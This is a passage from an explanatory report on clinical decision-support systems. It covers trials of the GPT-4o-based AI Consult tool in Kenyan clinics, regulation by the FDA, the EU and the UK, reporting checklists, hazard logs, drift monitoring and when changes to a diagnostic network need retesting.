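Other warning systems have had no visible effect. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a review, includes a stepped-wedge trial by Scott and colleagues of an alert for septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by infection. Nearly the same share of patients received early treatment with the alert (39.0%) as without it (38.9%), and antibiotics came no sooner. The review also describes an alert by Gallo and colleagues that required a nurse and a doctor to meet about the patient. Patients whose scores were just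 high enough to trigger it were about ten percentage points less likely to later need a higher level of care than patients whose scores were just too low. The two systems warned of different things, so the comparison is only weak evidence that an alert works better when it comes with a definite task.

### A language model in Kenyan clinics

The largest recent evidence comes from Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to read the officer's notes during the visit and warn of possible mistakes.

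An early version gave advice only when the officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct feedback. Penda then rebuilt the tool to run in the background. A green mark means no concern, a yellow mark comes with advice, and a red alert interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it before continuing.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 patient visits, some to officers who had the new version and some to officers who did not. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among officers who had it. That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. The effect grew after Penda began encouraging officers to use the tool. When staff telephoned patients later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and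 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. All but one of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same clinics that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group.

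The raw rate was slightly higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, which favours it. The adjustment allows for differences between clinics and between officers, and the two groups were spread very unevenly across clinics. One clinic saw 23% of the AI group's patients and 9% of the control group's, and another saw 2% and 13%. If patients at the first clinic were more likely to do badly whoever treated them, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial is compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or slight harm.

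As in the earlier study, the notes were better with AI Consult, and reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate. But the trial found no difference in how often officers treated fevers with the right antibiotics, recognised high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children. The tool responds to what officers write, so it may improve the record more than the care, and reviewers who see only the record cannot tell whether the care improved too.

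A panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate. Officers followed 19.5% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. About 4% of the alerts (42) were unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. If officers followed these at the same rate as alerts overall, they would have acted at least partly on 32 of them. The researchers found no serious harm caused by the tool, but the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

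One officer, Njeri, told a reporter she would have sent home an infant with a heart murmur "on any other day". She credits the tool with prompting her to refer the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect (Michigan Public, 2026). But nobody can say what would have happened without the tool, and reporters seldom hear about cases in which a false alert misled an officer.

Most patients in primary care get better whatever the officer decides, so a better diagnosis can change the outcome for only a few. If the tool reduced treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, before allowing for clustering. The Kenyan trial had fewer than half that number. Deaths and hospital admissions affected 31 patients in all, and Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000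 patients to detect an effect on these outcomes. A trial of a network for acute heart and lung disease would need fewer patients, because more of them would be at risk of a bad outcome. In the ePNa trial, about one in twelve patients treated before the tool was introduced died.

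## Who judges the evidence, and what must be checked after launch?

The law rarely requires a trial of patient outcomes before a diagnosis network goes on sale. What a developer must prove depends largely on the country and on the developer's stated purpose for the network.

### United States

American law exempts some decision-support software from the rules for medical devices. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. At a town hall for industry in March, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), staff went through the four criteria that exempt software must meet:

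1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the raw trace from a heart monitor.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

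The cardiopulmonary network probably meets the first two criteria, because a doctor enters the findings from the X-ray or heart tracing and the network never processes the image or the trace. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the full document, a radiologist's report and an annotated heart tracing both count as medical information. A ranked list of diagnoses meets the third criterion. The network resembles one of the FDA's examples, software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values. Even if the software names only one diagnosis, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules, provided the alternatives are highly improbable and the software meets the other criteria.

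The fourth criterion is harder to meet. The FDA reasons that a doctor making an urgent decision has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to rely on it too much. The FDA's examples of devices include software that identifies possible heart attacks from reported changes on a heart tracing and cardiac enzyme results. The cardiopulmonary network uses the same kinds of findings for the same purpose, so a version sold to emergency departments would almost certainly be a device.

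The developers would then need the FDA's permission to sell the network. They could try to show that it is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market or, if nothing comparable exists, submit evidence for a new type of device. The FDA may accept a study of old records for either route, so even a regulated network could reach doctors without a prospective evaluation.

Developers might avoid FDA review by stating a different purpose for the network. FDA staff said that use in acute care does not by itself make software a device. Developers could offer the network for puzzling patients who have been on a ward for a day, as a list of possibilities to consider without time pressure. If that purpose met the fourth criterion, they could sell the network without showing the FDA any evidence. The guidance recommends that they describe their data and validation studies to users and point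 out missing findings. To describe the 2016 network honestly, they would have to say that nobody had tested it on new patients. But the recommendations are not binding, and the FDA would not check the description before launch.

Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) reports critics' argument that the previous guidance, from 2022, added conditions with no basis in the statute and so held back useful software. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA's commissioner said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", and notes that the agency did not ask for public comment first. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the next day the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software. The decision-support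 guidance, reissued three weeks later, still refers developers to the withdrawn document.

### European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no comparable exemption for software that supports a diagnosis. It puts such software in class IIa by default, in class IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious deterioration, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed embolism can kill, so a literal reading would put the cardiopulmonary network in class III. Under EU guidance, the class also depends on how directly the software determines care, so a network that only informs the doctor could fall into a lower class. For all three classes, a notified body (an organisation that a government has authorised to assess devices) must approve the device before it goes on sale.

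The manufacturer must also carry out a clinical evaluation. For software, this means showing that the output has a scientifically valid link to the disease, that the software calculates it correctly, and that it performs well in the intended patients. Medical literature and software tests might satisfy the first two requirements for the cardiopulmonary network. Data from the 722 Italian patients could not satisfy the third, because the team used them to build the network. Class III devices normally need a clinical investigation, a planned study in patients. In the lower classes, the manufacturer has to justify the amount of evidence, and a test on existing records from other patients may be enough.

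A hospital that builds a network for its own patients can use it without a notified body's review if no equivalent device on the market meets those patients' needs. The hospital must still document that the network is safe and performs as intended, but no outsider has to approve that judgement in advance.

These rules may soon change under a reform that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). Lawyers disagree about its effect on software. Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic* (2025) expects some software to move to lower classes, and devices in the lowest class would need no notified body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* concludes that almost all medical software would stay in class IIa or above. The current regulation still applies, as the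 Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026).

The EU's AI Act will add duties on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight for devices that need assessment by a notified body. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since July, postponed these duties by a year to 2 August 2028. A network built largely from experts' knowledge probably counts as AI, since the Omnibus includes "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types that notified bodies may assess.

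Systems on the market by that date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and leave known faults unfixed, because fixing them could bring the whole system under the new duties.

### Britain

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which still follow the EU's older classification. Northern Ireland applies the current EU regulation. The cardiopulmonary network would count as a medical device, but its class would depend on its stated purpose. If it supplied decisive information for a diagnosis, it would probably be in class IIa and need outside assessment. If it only suggested possibilities, the developers could argue for class I, as Babylon did for its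 symptom checker.

The manufacturer of a class I device must evaluate the clinical evidence, but it declares compliance itself and then registers the device with the MHRA. This is another way for a network to reach doctors with little prospective evidence. The government decided in 2022 to move much of this software into higher classes, but the older classes apply until that change takes effect. Since June 2025, manufacturers have had to follow stricter rules on monitoring devices after launch and reporting serious incidents.

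The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two further standards for health software, DCB0129 for the manufacturer and DCB0160 for the hospital that installs the system. Both require a qualified clinician to oversee a record of possible harms and a written argument that the system is safe enough to use. Neither requires a prospective study of accuracy.

### What researchers should report

Hospitals deciding whether to buy a network can also read the published studies. Researchers have agreed on checklists for reporting each kind of study, so readers can find the details that matter.

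| Checklist | Kind of study | What a paper on a diagnosis network should explain |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Building or testing a prediction model | How the team chose patients, handled blanks and measured calibration |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Measuring diagnostic accuracy | Who made the reference diagnosis and whether they saw the network's answer |
| DECIDE-AI (2022) | First small-scale use in live care | How doctors used the network, what went wrong and what the team changed |
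| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trial | Which version the trial tested, who entered the findings and how the team analysed errors |

A paper can follow its reporting checklist perfectly and still describe a poor study. PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge the study itself. It covers the patients, the findings used for prediction, the diagnoses and the analysis, and it assesses how the model was built separately from how its performance was tested. A serious problem in any one area puts the performance test at high risk of bias.

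The table applies these questions to the scores in the cardiopulmonary paper of 2018, using details from its 2016 draft.

| Area | What Magrini and colleagues did | Risk of bias in the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Took a random sample, in blocks, of people admitted to six hospitals | Moderate, and higher if the network is for everyone who comes to an emergency department |
| Findings | Used routine records with many blanks, counted some blanks as normal, and included scans that reveal the diagnosis | High for the scores that use all findings |
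| Diagnoses | Had experts fill in some diseases from the discharge diagnosis | High, because the doctors who made that diagnosis knew the findings |
| Analysis | Built, repaired and scored the network on the same patients, with 16 to 93 cases per disease and no check of calibration | High |

The overall rating for the scores is therefore high risk of bias. The scores are unreliable estimates of the network's accuracy in new patients, though the network may still be accurate.

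The development work deserves a better rating. The team sampled patients at random. It kept patients with missing values and treated those values as unknown, since excluding every such patient would have left nobody. It also published the share of missing values for each variable and the number of parameters on which the doctors and the records differed. Much of the criticism in this table was possible only because of those figures. The paper discloses that Sanofi-Aventis, which sold a drug for treating embolisms, helped pay for data collection, though nothing suggests that this affected the network.

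The authors said a validation study was necessary, so it would be unfair to fault them for omitting it. But they went a little further than their evidence when they wrote that the scores suggest "a good diagnostic performance".

### A hazard log and a safety case

A network can have high average accuracy and still make rare errors that could kill someone. A hazard log lists such errors, with their causes, likely consequences and the measures that should prevent them.

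In aortic dissection, for example, the inner lining of the aorta, the body's largest artery, tears, and blood forces its way into the wall. The patient may have sudden chest pain, breathlessness and a positive clotting test, as in an embolism. But the standard treatment for an embolism, a drug that prevents clotting, can make bleeding from a dissection fatal.

The cardiopulmonary network includes dissection, but Magrini and colleagues report no score for it. Their records show no patient with either of the two scan findings that the network links directly to dissection, and only two patients with unequal pulses, another warning sign. The network's probabilities for dissection must therefore come largely from the doctors' estimates.

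Its graph also has no direct arrow from high blood pressure to dissection, which is questionable because high blood pressure is the most common risk factor. The only path goes through aortic aneurysm, a bulge in the artery. Once a doctor enters that the patient has no aneurysm, a history of high blood pressure no longer counts as a cause of dissection, even though many patients with a dissection have no known aneurysm.

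An entry in the hazard log might look like this.

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The network gives a patient with a dissection a high probability of embolism and a very low probability of dissection |
| Possible causes | Nobody compared the pulses in both arms; the graph understates the effect of high blood pressure; the screen hides unlikely diseases |
| Harm | The doctor prescribes an anti-clotting drug, and surgery comes too late |
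| Existing protection | The doctor may suspect a dissection anyway, or a scan may show it |
| New protection | The screen always shows dissection beside embolism, asks for the pulses in both arms, and warns the doctor to consider dissection before starting treatment |
| Evidence needed | Tests on past dissections, and observation of whether doctors notice the warning |
| Person responsible | A named clinician, who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable |

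A rough calculation helps with that decision. Suppose a hospital uses the network for 20,000 patients a year, of whom 20 have a dissection. If the network wrongly favours embolism in two of them and doctors notice half of these errors, one patient a year gets the wrong treatment. If the new protections catch 80% of the remaining errors, this falls to one patient every five years. These figures are invented, and a real team would need evidence for each, especially the 80%, because doctors may soon stop reading a warning that appears for every patient with chest pain.

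The safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each claim, that the whole system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. For example, the claim that scans will catch a missed aortic dissection needs evidence of how the hospital scans its patients, because a scan timed to show the arteries of the lungs can miss a tear in the aorta. If the hospital changes how it scans, that part of the argument may no longer hold. A safety case covers only the hazards that someone thought of, so the team has to add new ones as incidents occur.

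### Watching for drift

A network that was accurate at launch can become inaccurate without anyone changing it, which is called drift. The patients may change, for example when a nearby hospital closes its emergency department, or the tests may change. Suppose the network learned from a blood test that was positive in 90% of patients with heart attacks and 5% of other patients. The laboratory then buys a more sensitive test, which is positive in 98% of patients with heart attacks and 20% of others. If 10% of patients have a heart attack, the correct probability after a positive result falls from 67% to 35%, but the network still gives 67%.

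Monitoring the inputs can reveal such a change within days, because the share of positive tests rises suddenly. Hospitals should also watch for a sudden increase in missing values, which may mean that a connection between two computer systems has failed.

Checking the predictions takes longer. Suppose the network's probabilities for one month's patients add up to 40 embolisms. If the probabilities are accurate, doctors should find between about 28 and 52 embolisms in 95% of such months. But a hospital that monitors nine diseases with limits this narrow would have a false alarm in more than a third of months. Widening the limits to about 21 and 59 would reduce this to roughly 2% of months, but real problems would take longer to detect. If a hospital sees 20 embolisms a month and the share that the network misses doubles from 5% to 10%, the running total of missed embolisms would typically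 take about nine months to cross limits set the same way.

For a disease as rare as dissection, counting is nearly useless, and the hospital has to investigate each missed case.

The hospital should agree on stopping rules before launch, before anyone has a reason to defend the network. It might suspend the network immediately if a wrong answer contributed to a death, hide the probability for one disease if the count crosses the wider limits, and switch the network off if an important input fails. Someone on duty needs the authority to take these steps at any hour, and doctors need to know how to work without the network.

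### When the network influences its own test

Once doctors use the network, its answers affect the diagnoses that the hospital later uses to check it. Suppose 1,000 patients have a true embolism risk of 3%, but the network gives each of them 1.5%, so the doctors scan none of them. Of the 30 patients with an embolism, ten come back and receive the correct diagnosis, and the other 20 are never recorded as having one. The recorded rate is 1%, so the network appears to overestimate the risk when it gives half the true figure. If the developers update the network with these records, they will make the error worse.

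As in a prospective study, the hospital can limit this problem with follow-up and a random sample of scans. It can also ask doctors to record their own diagnosis before they see the network's. This shows how often doctors change their diagnosis after seeing the network's, and reviewers can then examine those cases, although it does not reveal the true diagnosis. Developers should not update the network automatically from diagnoses it helped produce.

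### Which changes need a new test?

Correcting one probability in a network can change its estimates for other diseases. In the first worked example, a breathless patient had a 39% probability of heart failure. Suppose the developers raise the probability that pneumonia causes breathlessness from 50% to 80% and change nothing else. The patient's probability of heart failure falls to 35%, because pneumonia is now a better explanation for the breathlessness. Developers who tested only the network's pneumonia estimates would miss this change.

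| Change | What could go wrong | Test before release |
|---|---|---|
| Screen layout or wording | Doctors misread a probability or overlook a warning | Trial with users |
| New calculation software | A bug or a different shortcut alters the answers | Rerun stored cases and compare every probability |
| Disease frequencies or other probabilities | Related diseases become too likely or too unlikely | Check ranking, calibration and dangerous misses in patients not used for the change |
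| New disease, finding or arrow | Answers change in ways that are hard to predict | New external validation, then a silent trial |
| New purpose, such as ruling out embolism instead of suggesting it | Errors that were once harmless become dangerous | New evaluation for that purpose |

Local recalibration falls in the third row.

Regulators also need to know about important changes. In the United States, a developer can ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. For a network, the plan might allow yearly updates to disease frequencies and specify the test that each new version must pass. Adding a disease to the network would probably fall outside such a plan and need a new application.

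### The case for asking less

Delay can also harm patients. The six Italian hospitals admitted about 35,000 people with heart and lung complaints a year. If a network could prevent one death for every 5,000 of them, each year of delay would mean seven avoidable deaths at those hospitals alone. The Members' Research Service reports that an official evaluation found the EU's device rules had delayed patients' access to devices and created unnecessary costs. Strict rules for networks may also push doctors towards general chatbots, which their makers do not sell as medical devices.

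If the network instead caused one additional death per 5,000 patients, the same arithmetic gives seven additional deaths a year from early release. Without a study, nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth. The delay can also be short, since those hospitals could enrol enough patients in about six weeks to measure sensitivity for embolism, though follow-up would take longer. A hospital group can then introduce the network in stages, so that some patients benefit while researchers measure its effect.

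Supporters of lighter rules also point out that doctors can overrule the network. This argument is good when a doctor has time to think and enough information to recognise a mistake, but weaker in an emergency, where the FDA expects over-reliance to increase. A doctor also won't overrule the network when both make the same mistake, as they easily could with a dissection that looks like an embolism.

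A compromise would be to launch early and rely on monitoring to catch problems. This could work for frequent errors that doctors notice quickly, but it would work much less well for rare or hidden ones. In the earlier example, where the share of missed embolisms doubled, the hospital would miss about nine additional embolisms before its alarm went off.
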